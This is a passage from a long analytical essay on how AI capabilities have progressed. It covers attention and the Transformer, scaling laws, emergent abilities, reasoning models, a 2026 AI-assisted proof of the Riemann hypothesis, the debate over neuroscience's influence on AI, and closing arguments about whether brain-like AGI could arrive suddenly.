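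| Word | Key | Score | Score ÷ 2 | e to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0, 0 |
| river | 2, 0, 0, 1 | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 1, 0 |
| bank | 0, 1, 2, 0 | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 0.5, 0.5 |

"Bank" started evenly split between water and money. After the update it has 0.67 × 1 + 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.79 for water and 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.12 for money. In a real network the numbers don't have such clear meanings, and the lists are much longer. The first Transformer ran eight of these comparisons in parallel in each layer.

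The program can do this for every word at once. Since the comparison ignores word order, the program first adds to each word a signal marking its position. The main drawback is that a text twice as long needs four times as many comparisons.

### A translation problem

Attention began in machine translation. The neural translators of 2014 used one recurrent network to encode the whole source sentence as a fixed-length list of numbers, and a second to produce the translation from that list. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the fixed length was a bottleneck, so they kept a separate list for each source word. Before writing each new word, the second network calculated how much weight to give each list.

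On a standard English–French test, attention raised the score of a network trained on sentences of up to 50 words from 17.8 to 26.8 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs from 0 to 100. Long sentences improved most. The network without attention had translated a doctor's "status as a health care worker" as his state of health. Moses, an older system built from phrase tables, still scored higher, at 33.3, partly because the neural networks had vocabularies of only 30,000 words in each language. In 2015, Luong, Pham and Manning's *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* reported a gain of 5 points over systems without attention from using only a few source words at a time.

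These systems added attention to recurrent networks. Vaswani and colleagues kept the attention and dropped the recurrence. They gave three reasons: less computation per layer for sentences of ordinary length, more work that processors can do in parallel, and a shorter path between distant words. Here are the best single models on two translation tests, with the number of arithmetic operations needed to train each for French:

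| Model | Date | English–German | English–French | Operations (French) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent system | September 2016 | 24.6 | 39.9 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Google's mixture of experts | January 2017 | 26.0 | 40.6 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Facebook's convolutional system | May 2017 | 25.2 | 40.5 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Transformer | June 2017 | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The Transformer's scores were not a large jump. The best German score had risen by 1.4 points in the four months to January 2017, and at that pace a further 2.4 points would have taken six and a half months. The Transformer gained them in four and a half, which put it about two months ahead of the trend, or three on the French test, though a four-month trend is very weak evidence. The reduction in computation was a bigger change, since the Transformer beat the previous leader with about a fifth as much.

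### Psychology in the name

In *The co-evolution of neuroscience and AI*, a report on a 2024 Stanford symposium, Huckins writes that Transformers resemble no brain network but "trace their genealogy to attention research in psychology". The evidence for that genealogy is thin. Neither the 2014 paper nor the 2017 one cites any research on human attention. In an account printed in the newsletter Turing Post, Bahdanau recalls starting with two "cursors" that moved through the source and the translation. He then thought of letting the network learn where to put the cursor, an idea that came partly from his own experience of translation exercises when learning English at school, in which "your gaze shifts back and forth". His working name for the method was RNNsearch, and Bengio proposed the word "attention" when the paper was nearly finished.

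The case for psychology is slightly stronger. Computer-vision researchers had already built networks that processed a picture in a series of glimpses, as the eye does, and Bengio's group knew this work. In October 2014 Alex Graves and colleagues at DeepMind published the Neural Turing Machine, which retrieved items from a memory by their similarity to a query. They compared it to human working memory. But two groups working separately reached much the same mechanism within weeks, so it would probably have been found soon anyway.

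The attention mechanism has also moved away from biology. *From generative AI to the brain* describes top-down attention in the brain as signals from higher regions that adjust how sensory areas respond. Grace Lindsay's 2020 review, *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, judges the Transformer less like biological attention than the recurrent translators were, because it has no recurrence and no obvious top-down control. She suggests that the closest match in psychology is priming, in which people recognise "doctor" faster after reading "hospital". The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* adds that attention multiplies activities by other activities, which would be awkward for neurons, whereas most network operations multiply activities by weights.

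Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist who wants AI to borrow more from biology, told Paul Middlebrooks (2024), in *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*, that Transformers are "almost a counterexample" to his field's successes. He attributes their success to how well they suit graphics processors. The remark deserves some weight because it goes against his interest, and his explanation agrees with the reasons the Google team gave in 2017.

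Researchers have since looked for something like attention in the brain, as they did with backpropagation. In *Short-term Hebbian learning can implement transformer-like attention*, Ellwood (2024) calls the connection "tenuous". He shows, however, that neurons could do the comparison attention requires if synapses briefly strengthen when two cells fire together. Others have found that a Transformer's weights partly match where readers look, though *Through the Looking Glass* warns that this doesn't show a shared mechanism.

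Zador is closer to the truth than Huckins. The Transformer inherits older ideas borrowed from the brain, such as rectifiers and simple units with learned connections. But nobody can name a finding about attention that its designers used, so there is no date from which to measure a lag.

### The bitter lesson and its limits

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gives the best-known explanation of why designs like this succeed. Researchers usually plan as if their computing power will stay the same, in which case the quickest way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the task. This works at first but later stops working. Meanwhile, computation gets exponentially cheaper, and eventually a simpler method that can use more of it does better. Sutton names two such methods, search and learning. His examples include the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching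 vast numbers of moves, and the statistical speech recognisers that outperformed programs with built-in knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

Sutton's argument is compatible with learning from the brain. He objects to building in what he calls "the contents of minds", such as human ideas about space or objects, and wants machines that can discover things as people can. A learning rule found in animals would be the kind of general method he recommends, and his own temporal-difference learning came partly from the study of animal learning.

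His examples also come from the winning side. The essay doesn't count the general methods that researchers scaled up without success, and it lists convolution among the few ideas that modern vision systems kept, although that is itself a piece of built-in knowledge. (Vision transformers removed most of it the following year.)

In Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton was unsure whether language models are an example of the bitter lesson. They use enormous amounts of computation, but they also build in human knowledge because they learn from human writing. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Patel replied that such systems could start from a language model, and much of the progress since late 2024 has come from doing that.

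Other limits appear where data is scarce. Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *The FIL Hypothesis*, point out that a purely data-driven learner needs huge numbers of verified attempts, which it can't get if each check takes a long time. When they tested this on writing efficient code for graphics processors, a method with built-in expert knowledge beat the data-driven ones. *Epistemic Compression* (2026) argues that simple methods with built-in knowledge also do better where conditions keep changing, because past data then becomes a poor guide. Neither limit has applied much to text, code or mathematics, where data is plentiful or a computer can check the answers.

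### Predicting the loss

Scaling would be a gamble if nobody could tell in advance what more computation would buy. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that they could. They measured a language model's loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the word that actually comes next. If that probability is 0.15, for instance, the loss is −ln 0.15 = 1.9. As compute grew, the loss fell along a smooth curve over more than seven powers of ten. One form of the curve is:

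L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

L is the loss and C is the compute. E is the loss that remains however much compute is used, since nobody can predict every next word. A sets the starting level of the rest of the loss, and α sets how quickly that part shrinks as compute grows. In their own experiments, Gundlach and colleagues used E = 1.9 and measured α = 0.093.

If the removable part of the loss is 1.0 at some starting budget and the total is 2.9, ten times the compute multiplies the removable part by 10^(−0.093) = 0.81, so the total falls to 2.71. A thousand times the compute brings it to 2.43. Halving the removable part takes about 1,700 times the compute. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who used different text and split it into words differently, measured an exponent of 0.154, which would reduce that figure to about 90. Small differences in the exponent therefore greatly affect plans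 for expensive training runs.

These forecasts can be very accurate. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss before training finished, based on models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. But the loss is an average over all kinds of text and doesn't directly give the chance that a model can write a working program.

### Predicting abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google and elsewhere listed dozens of abilities that small models lacked and larger ones had, and called these abilities emergent. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 were very bad at short sums, but the version with 13 billion parameters began to get them right. They argued that nobody could have predicted this by extrapolating from the small models.

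Rylan Schaeffer, who also took part in the grid cell dispute, replied in 2023 with Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. If a model doing addition gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time, it gets the whole answer right 3% of the time (0.5⁵). At 70% per digit, that rises to 17%, and at 90%, to 59%. The score stays near zero and then rises sharply, even though the skill improves steadily. On BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for near misses.

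This explained a lot, but it didn't make the abilities easy to predict. A partly correct sum is useless to someone who needs the right answer, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until the model's loss fell below a certain value, even when answers received partial credit.

In more recent work, scores on particular tasks have still been hard to predict from the loss. In 2025 Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho collected published attempts to do so and found that the simple relationship held in 39% of cases. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) proposes that predictability depends on how much usable information a task gives the learner, and it ranks kinds of task accordingly. The theory is worth testing because a wrong ranking would refute it.

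*Ring-Zero* (2026) trained two language models with rewards alone, with no worked solutions to copy. The model with 104 billion parameters needed an extra, hand-designed reward before it would lay out its reasoning clearly and check its own answers. The model with a trillion parameters started doing both without it. A researcher who had seen only the smaller model might reasonably have concluded that the extra reward was essential. However, two model sizes are too few to show whether the change between them was sudden.

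### Where the savings came from

Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI estimated that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. For language, Anson Ho and colleagues fitted curves to hundreds of published models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) and estimated a 22,000-fold fall from 2012 to 2023, or a halving about every eight months.

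Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out what had produced such a large saving. They removed improvements from small models one at a time and found that most were worth less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, together with published estimates for better data and other methods they couldn't test, came to under 100-fold. The rest appeared only when they looked at how the gains grew with scale. They estimated the total at 3,360-fold for the compute budgets of 2023:

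| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM, a standard recurrent network, to the Transformer | 352-fold |
| A better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold |

The second row refers to the 2022 finding by Hoffmann's team that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained on. The first row accounts for 72% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The Transformer's gain was 77-fold at 2017 budgets and has grown since, because the LSTM makes poorer use of extra compute and so the gap widens as models get larger.

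These figures are extrapolated from networks of at most 29 million parameters, and estimates of the Transformer's share of progress vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* includes a calculation based on a 7-fold gain, in which the Transformer accounts for a fifth of nine years' progress, or nearly two years. Gundlach and colleagues quote a 60-fold gain from the same paper, which would raise the share to about two fifths.

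The apparent speed of progress also depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger modern Transformers seems to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage over an older Transformer. If the calculation is right, much of what forecasters had recorded as a steady stream of new ideas was the growing benefit of one idea, the 2017 Transformer, as budgets rose.

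Better data may explain a good deal of the rest. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han, 2026) compared a model design from 2019 with one from 2025, and did the same for text collections from those years. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 collection drew on the whole web and used a trained program to pick out the most useful pages. Most of the improvement seemed to come from the text, though Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that the work on models hardly mattered. Epoch AI likewise thinks "algorithmic progress" may be a misnomer for what is mostly better data. Nobody in this debate credits any of the savings to a finding about the brain.

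### Reasoning models and the current trend

OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. Developers train such a model by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so that it learns to write out intermediate steps, find mistakes and try again. Wei and colleagues had found in 2022 that large models did better if their prompts included examples with the steps written out.

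Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in initial training compute, though reasoning models cost more to run. That gain equals 1.6 years of ordinary growth in compute. The immediate gain on Epoch AI's capability index was smaller, equal to roughly nine months of progress.

The change in pace has mattered more. At the old rate, the best score would have risen from GPT-4's 126 in March 2023 to 147 by September 2026. The best public model that month, GPT-6 Astra, scored 166, about three years ahead of the old rate. But that score was almost exactly what the previous two years' pace would have predicted. If GPT-4 lay on the old line, adding the one-off step and the faster growth since September 2024 gives 168.

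The length of software tasks that models can complete follows the same pattern. At the recent pace of tenfold growth a year, models move about eleven months further ahead of the old trend every year. A lead of several years can build up without any single leap, but people who check on AI only occasionally will think one happened.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, that is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several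 checking programs the next day. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", ran to more than 250,000 pages.

The public was astonished. Euronews published *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) within days, and Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, called the proof "as historic as it gets". The 167 years that the problem had stood open don't measure how fast machines were improving, even though they make the proof feel like an enormous jump.

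Proving a conjecture is an extreme case of all-or-nothing scoring. The conjecture is either proved or it isn't, so there is no trend line for the proof to depart from. Suppose a proof needs 200 consecutive correct steps. A system that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete the proof about 2% of the time. At 99.5% per step it will succeed about 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 82%. This calculation is simplified, because real systems can check steps and go back, but it shows how a small gain in reliability can turn an almost certain failure into a likely success.

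There was also warning, since OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in September. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published a stronger solution. Claude also had human help with the Riemann proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

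Dated forecasts are a better guide to what informed people expected. These four concern easier or vaguer goals than the Riemann hypothesis:

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 2016: machine-learning researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave even odds only after 2050 that AI would routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | AI helped to settle a leading conjecture in 2026 |
| 2021: professional forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022 | 50.3% |
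| 2022: Paul Christiano gave 8%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky at least 16%, for AI reaching gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Two systems did so in July 2025 |
| 2023: the mathematician Terence Tao expected the AI of 2026 to be "a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research" if used properly | Close to what happened |

The clearest forecasting miss was on MATH, where the same forecasters hadn't expected a score of about 50% until 2025. Google's Minerva reached that score three years early by combining existing techniques: a very large model, extra training on mathematical text, written-out steps and a vote among many attempted answers. Christiano and Yudkowsky made their forecasts while arguing about whether AI would advance smoothly or in leaps. Yudkowsky, who expected leaps, came closer, but neither thought the result likely.

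The Riemann proof surprised the public and came far sooner than most experts would have guessed a decade earlier, but there is no evidence that it broke a measured trend in AI capability. The public indices can't rule out a break either, because laboratories may use stronger models internally than they release.

### Steps of one to three years

Gains in compute put the main changes of method since 2017 on a single scale:

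| Change | Gain | Years of compute growth at 4.1-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | 77-fold at 2017 budgets | 3.1 |
| Better balance of size and text, 2022 | 3.7-fold at 2023 budgets | 0.9 |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 10-fold | 1.6 |

That is roughly one notable step every three years, and none comes near the ten years of progress that would count as a moderate discontinuity. Between the steps, progress came from larger budgets, better data and many small improvements. The Transformer looks large here partly because its rivals used compute so inefficiently, and nobody in 2017 could have measured its eventual value.

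Loss has been the easiest to predict, overall capability somewhat harder, and particular achievements the hardest. When forecasts were wrong, they were mostly too cautious. Whether people are surprised also depends on whether they have access to the models. Zador told Middlebrooks that until the week he tried ChatGPT, he had insisted that no language model could be good without some link between its words and the physical world. People at DeepMind and Google who were already using such models told him he was wrong.

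The next advance may be harder to predict. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that Sutskever, one of the makers of AlexNet, predicted that an age of scaling was ending and that progress from 2026 would again depend on research. Gundlach and colleagues also suspect that future gains will need new architectures instead of refinements. They point out that a new method could do worse than existing ones in small tests and outperform them only with far more compute, in which case nobody would recognise its advantage until somebody paid for a large training run.

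## The dispute over how much AI owes to neuroscience, 2017 to 2026

Since 2017 a number of well-known scientists have argued that AI researchers should look to the brain for any new architectures they need, and have asked for money to do so. They argue mainly from history, and their critics accept most of the same facts. The Transmitter's history of the field presents von Neumann's 1945 computer design, with its single citation to McCulloch and Pitts, as a sign of how much computing owes to brain research. The Transmitter's essay *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* also mentions the design, but argues that AI has since developed separately from neuroscience and will probably continue to.

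### The case for more brain research

Hassabis et al., writing from DeepMind in 2017, argued that understanding brains better could play "a vital role in building intelligent machines". They wrote that AI and neuroscience had a long common history but now communicated less. Their recent examples of neuroscience's influence included attention and episodic memory, the memory of particular events, which they connected with experience replay. Neither is a clear case of borrowing, since Bahdanau traced his idea for attention to school translation exercises and Lin's work on experience replay cited no research on the hippocampus.

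*Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022; published in a journal in 2023) went further. Its 27 authors, who include Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Jeff Hawkins, called neuroscience "an essential driver of progress" in AI and wanted a large research effort in NeuroAI, the area where the two fields overlap. One author, Matthew Botvinick, had also co-written the 2017 paper, so the two papers are not fully independent endorsements.

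Zador and colleagues rely on four main historical examples in their manifesto, and only one holds up well. Hubel and Wiesel's recordings did lead to convolutional networks. Von Neumann's design shaped computers in general, not learning machines in particular. Zador and colleagues trace reinforcement learning to both animal behaviour and neural activity, but the link to neural activity is doubtful. Sutton and Barto knew of Eric Kandel's research on how nerve cells get used to a repeated stimulus, but the dopamine recordings that fit their learning rule came after the rule itself. Zador and colleagues call attention-based networks only "loosely inspired" by the brain, and even that claim has little support.

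The 27 also concede that engineers now borrow from neuroscience far less often, and that what they borrow is often decades old. The 27 call this a missed opportunity, because programmes such as the US BRAIN Initiative have produced an enormous amount of new knowledge. But engineers may have looked at it and found little they could use. The decline fits either explanation, so it doesn't by itself justify more funding.

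Zador and his co-authors also argue from evolution, which doesn't depend on the history of AI. Animals have been evolving ways to sense and move for more than 500 million years, while abstract thought, which the robotics pioneer Hans Moravec called "a new trick", is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. They infer that most of the work in building general intelligence is matching a mouse's abilities, and that the step from there to human abilities would be much smaller.

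They therefore propose an "embodied Turing test". In Alan Turing's original test, a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. An artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, passes the embodied version if nobody can distinguish its behaviour from the real animal's. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. Researchers would start with worms and flies, move on to fish and rodents, and end with primates, using recordings of each animal's behaviour, body and brain.

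Machines have not gained abilities in that order since 2022. Claude and a mathematician have proved the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody has announced a machine whose behavior could pass for a beaver's. Machines learned to reason abstractly without first acquiring an animal's motor skills, because they could learn from human writing and from problems with checkable answers. The argument is still a good one for robots. As the manifesto pointed out, no machine in 2022 could walk to a shelf, take down a chess set, set up the pieces and play, let alone build a nest or care for young. Text contains much less information about how to do these physical tasks than about mathematics.

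Energy is the other area where brains have a clear lead. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours, according to the manifesto. A brain running on 20 watts would need about 5,700 years to use that much. The comparison is a little unfair because it ignores both the evolution that shaped the brain and the millions of people one trained model can serve.

The manifesto first calls for researchers trained in both fields, and suggests that a shortage of them might explain the decades between the cat experiments and modern convolutional networks. The shortage could explain only part of the delay. Fukushima turned the 1962 wiring scheme into a working network 18 years after it was published, and someone with the right training might have done so sooner. But AlexNet came another 32 years after his network, and more neuroscientists could not have supplied the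 graphics processors or the millions of labelled photographs it used.

### Do brain data reveal their own principles?

Gershman's studies of convolution and reinforcement learning led him to think that biology influenced both less than people believe. AI researchers who look to the brain usually say they want its computational principles, not its anatomical details. Gershman's more general objection is that an "innocent eye" can't find those principles just by looking at the data. Statistical software doesn't solve the problem. If a program reduces the activity of 1,000 neurons to three curves, somebody still needs a theory to work out what the curves are for.

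He argues that most of those theories came from outside biology. Fourier analysis, for example, breaks a complicated pattern into simple waves. Vision scientists adopted it and began measuring how cells respond to stripes of different widths, which they would have had little reason to do without the mathematics. Claude Shannon's information theory, developed for communication systems, led to the idea that the senses encode the world efficiently, without wasting signals on what is predictable. Models of how a network settles on a stored memory came from statistical mechanics, the physics of large numbers of particles. Models of how an animal accumulates evidence before it chooses came from statistical decision theory.

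A 2017 experiment by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording supports him. They applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor of the kind used in early Atari consoles, while it ran games such as Donkey Kong and Space Invaders. They could record every part of the chip perfectly, which physiologists cannot do with a brain. When they disabled its transistors one at a time, they found some whose loss stopped one game but not the others. Each of these transistors does some elementary operation that one game happens to need, so it would be wrong to call any of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". The methods found plenty of structure but did not explain how the chip works, which its designers already knew. Kording later signed the 2022 manifesto, so he evidently did not think the difficulty was a reason to give up.

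Observation can come before theory, and Gershman's argument would go too far if it denied this. Hubel and Wiesel found edge-detecting cells because the edge of a glass slide cast a shadow, not because a theory had predicted them. But Fukushima, who used their discovery to build a machine, already had a network that learned. Because he knew it failed when a letter moved, he could tell which part of the physiology to use and which to ignore.

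Supporters of brain-inspired AI can reply that inspiration will always be loose, since nobody could copy every detail of the brain. Gershman agrees, but he thinks this makes the word "inspiration" nearly meaningless, and that only someone who already has a computational framework can choose which details to copy. If he is right, more data will not help much until researchers have better questions. That would explain why Patel, speaking at the National Academies forum, could not see that costly brain experiments had helped anyone build a large language model.

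### Convergence as a clue

Gershman suggests looking for convergence instead of inspiration. If engineers propose an algorithm and neuroscientists then find evidence for it in the brain, he considers this a good clue that the algorithm is on the right track, at least for building human-like intelligence. He considers such a match neither necessary nor sufficient. It would be most useful when existing benchmarks can't separate competing methods, because the brain could then serve as another benchmark. Hassabis et al. had also given neuroscience this role, which they called "validation", so the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

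Gershman's example is randomness. Neurons fire irregularly, and researchers have suggested that this noise helps an animal try new actions, escape from a mediocre solution or represent uncertainty by sampling different possibilities. All these suggestions draw on engineering or statistics. Engineers have built chips that compute with random impulses and use far less energy than ordinary chips. Gershman adds, however, that it is not yet clear which biological details matter for their performance.

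A match between an AI method and the brain should count for less if researchers could easily have found one anyway. Suppose a method has a 50% chance of being good, and neuroscientists would find signs of it in the brain 60% of the time if it were good and 20% of the time if it were not. Finding a match then raises the chance that the method is good to 75%. But the brain is large and varied, and scientists tend to search it for whatever method is fashionable. If they would find something similar 90% of the time for a good method and 80% of the time for a bad one, a match raises the chance only to 53%.

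The match between dopamine and the temporal-difference error is the best case for convergence, because it was precise and covered three patterns of firing. But TD-Gammon had been playing strong backgammon for several years by the time Schultz, Dayan and Montague described the match. An investor who chose methods by their resemblance to the brain would have rated backpropagation and the Transformer poorly, though language models depend on these two most. In 1989 Crick had good reasons to think that brains did not use backpropagation, and according to The Transmitter, the Transformer lacks internal dynamics and has no way to tell time.

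Language models predict activity in the brain's language areas well. But researchers discovered this after the models were working, and the match could arise even without a shared mechanism, because people and models learn from similar language. This similarity therefore seems more useful for understanding brains than for choosing what to build.

### Counting citations

In October 2026, *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI*, published in The Transmitter, presented a citation analysis by Renato Duarte, a neuroscience researcher at the University of Coimbra in Portugal. Such an analysis treats citations between papers in the two fields as a sign that one field has drawn on the other. Duarte found that the connection is real and growing, but narrow. Neuroscience mostly takes tools from AI, and much of what AI takes from neuroscience is classical concepts. He writes that AI's recent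 achievements owe neuroscience "surprisingly little in their actual machinery". He still wants to widen the exchange, because the human brain is the only known system with fully general intelligence.

One such tool is DeepLabCut, a program that tracks animals' movements automatically. The Transmitter notes that people often leave such programs out of "NeuroAI", because using AI to analyse data is no different in neuroscience than in other sciences. Citation counts probably exaggerate the importance of tools, since scientists are expected to cite the software and equipment they use. The Transmitter's *What are the most cited neuroscience papers from the past 30 years* covers 12 leading journals from 1994 to 2024, and its lists include several technical advances, such as the Neuropixels 2.0 probe for recording from neurons.

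For old concepts, however, citation counts should understate what AI owes to neuroscience. An engineer who adds a convolutional layer doesn't have to cite experiments on cats, and hardly anyone cites McCulloch and Pitts when using an artificial neuron. If classical concepts are prominent in the analysis despite this, newer findings are probably contributing very little. The manifesto's complaint about decades-old findings also suggests this.

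The Transmitter published two replies. One of them, *Citation graphs may underestimate neuroscience's influence on AI*, proposes tracing the people who carried ideas between the fields, though it acknowledges that this is less quantitative. DeepMind is a good test of the proposal. The citations in the 2013 Atari paper show no debt to research on memory, while tracing people would reveal Hassabis's training in neuroscience. But his training doesn't show that the engineers needed it to arrive at replay.

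David Sussillo's career raises the same difficulty. He is a computational neuroscientist who signed the 2022 manifesto. He spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs while also holding a post at Stanford. A list of people who moved between the fields would include him, but it would not show which ideas moved with him. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), an interview with Sussillo, describes the two fields' paths as divergent. Its introduction suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while any help from neuroscience to AI may take much longer.

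The other reply, *The rising absolute number of neuro-inspired AI papers represents a substantial footprint*, objects to judging influence by neuroscience's share of a rapidly growing field. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI papers draw on neuroscience in one year, and 500 of 25,000 do so ten years later. The number has risen fivefold, while the share has fallen from 10% to 2%. The number is a better measure of how much brain-inspired research people are doing, while the share is a better measure of how much of AI depends on it. The reply also points out that many design choices in current AI parallel supposed properties of the brain. This is weaker evidence of influence, because engineers may have arrived at those choices independently.

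### Is the influence declining?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had made the argument about shares in 2022. Within about a week of the manifesto's release, a commentator argued online that so many eminent signatories made brain-based AI more likely than it had seemed. Christiano disagreed, replying that scaling up simple systems was working much better than almost all sceptics had expected and that the relative importance of insights from neuroscience "has been consistently decaying over time". The manifesto was trying to revive a view that had been losing support, so its 27 signatories were no evidence against the trend.

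Christiano cited a survey of researchers who work on language processing. About 17% thought that scaling would solve practically any problem, and he would have bet that the share was below 5% before 2018. In the same survey, 60% expected linguistics or cognitive science to inspire one of the top five results of 2030, which he thought was probably a record low. The commentator replied that if support for scaling had risen from 5% to 17% in four years, a straight line would take it to 56% by 2035, and he doubted that anyone should trust such a projection. The 5% was also Christiano's guess, not a survey result. Researchers' predictions are only indirect evidence of which approaches have worked so far.

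Another participant expected brain scanners to change the trend. He suggested that functional MRI might become a hundred times sharper within ten years, and that AI developers could then train models on recordings of whole brains. Christiano agreed that more detailed measurements might give AI more directly useful insights, but he did not expect them to come from functional MRI. The technique detects changes in blood flow, which lag neurons' activity by several seconds, so a sharper picture would still miss individual impulses.

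A participant with some technical background in brain-like hardware took a middle position. He said that animals do better than deep learning on power efficiency, feedback connections and complex internal dynamics, all of which deep learning does badly, but he wasn't sure that general intelligence requires any of them. He guessed that deep learning would reach general intelligence first because of its scale and head start, even if a more brain-like method could do the same with far less computation. He expected neuroscience to be most useful for machines that must sense and move with little power, and the manifesto is also most convincing about those machines.

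Christiano never said how to measure "relative importance", but developments in the four years since have mostly supported his claim. Bigger budgets, better data and reasoning models produced the main gains, and none of them required a new finding about the brain. Reasoning models complicate his claim a little because they made reinforcement learning central to language models, and that method developed partly from the psychology of animal learning. An old insight can therefore become more important again without a new discovery in neuroscience.

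### Influence and capability

A paper can cite neuroscience for an idea that makes no lasting difference to what machines can do. AlexNet's makers named the biological source of its lateral inhibition, but a deeper network soon did without it. Weight sharing mattered far more to AlexNet, although Fukushima had no direct evidence that real neurons share weights. A citation count would therefore show a clear debt to neuroscience for the less useful idea and a doubtful one for the more useful idea.

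Surveys, signatures and careers can show what researchers believed, read or studied, but not how much worse a program would have scored without a particular finding, or how soon somebody else would have thought of it. To answer those questions, researchers have to compare the program with a well-tuned baseline and check the dates of independent inventions. Neither the 2022 manifesto nor Christiano's reply to it offers such a comparison.

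## Would a brain-like algorithm arrive suddenly?

Findings about the brain have so far reached AI slowly, usually one piece at a time. A finding about the general way the brain learns could affect AI more abruptly if intelligence depends on something simple. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* calls this the "one algorithm" argument. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) People can discover a simple technology in a few steps, perhaps only one, and if it is also very valuable, each step brings a large gain.

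Supporters of the argument have several reasons for thinking that intelligence is simple. It evolved fairly quickly. The kinds of thinking that Go players use might be nearly all that other intellectual work requires. Deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, might even be the algorithm already, with only hardware and adjustments missing. Progress would then ordinarily be gradual, so the case for a jump is stronger if nobody has found the algorithm yet.

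AI Impacts finds the argument weak, because people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps have been rare. The group would change its mind if it learned both that intelligence is unusually simple even compared with other inventions, which is a question about the brain, and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps that its searches missed.

### An algorithm in the cortex

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, expects brain-like AGI to "foom", slang for becoming enormously more capable in a very short time. Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical general AI that runs learning algorithms similar to those of the human brain. Byrnes expects a small group to build it with little money and almost no warning.

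Byrnes's argument starts with the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It contains about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He thinks nearly all of it runs the same learning algorithm, starting from random connections, and that this algorithm accounts for most of human intelligence. The design also has to fit in the rather small genome, and evolution had little time to change it after the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated. Yet people with this design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which had much to do with life on the African savannah.

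Nobody knows how the cortex works. Researchers have proposed dozens of theories about what its layers do, but the simulations based on them have no practical use. A complete and correct theory would let a programmer build something that does what the cortex does, so Byrnes concludes that at least one very important learning algorithm is still undiscovered.

Readers of the essay raised several objections to this step. One pointed out that even a small genome has room for perhaps 20 separate innovations. Each small change in evolution had to be useful when it appeared, so a partial copy of the brain's algorithm should be partly useful too. Another reader replied that engineers may copy the parts in a different order. The steam engine developed through many cruder engines that all worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in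 place. Evolution therefore shows that a gradual route exists, but engineers may not follow it.

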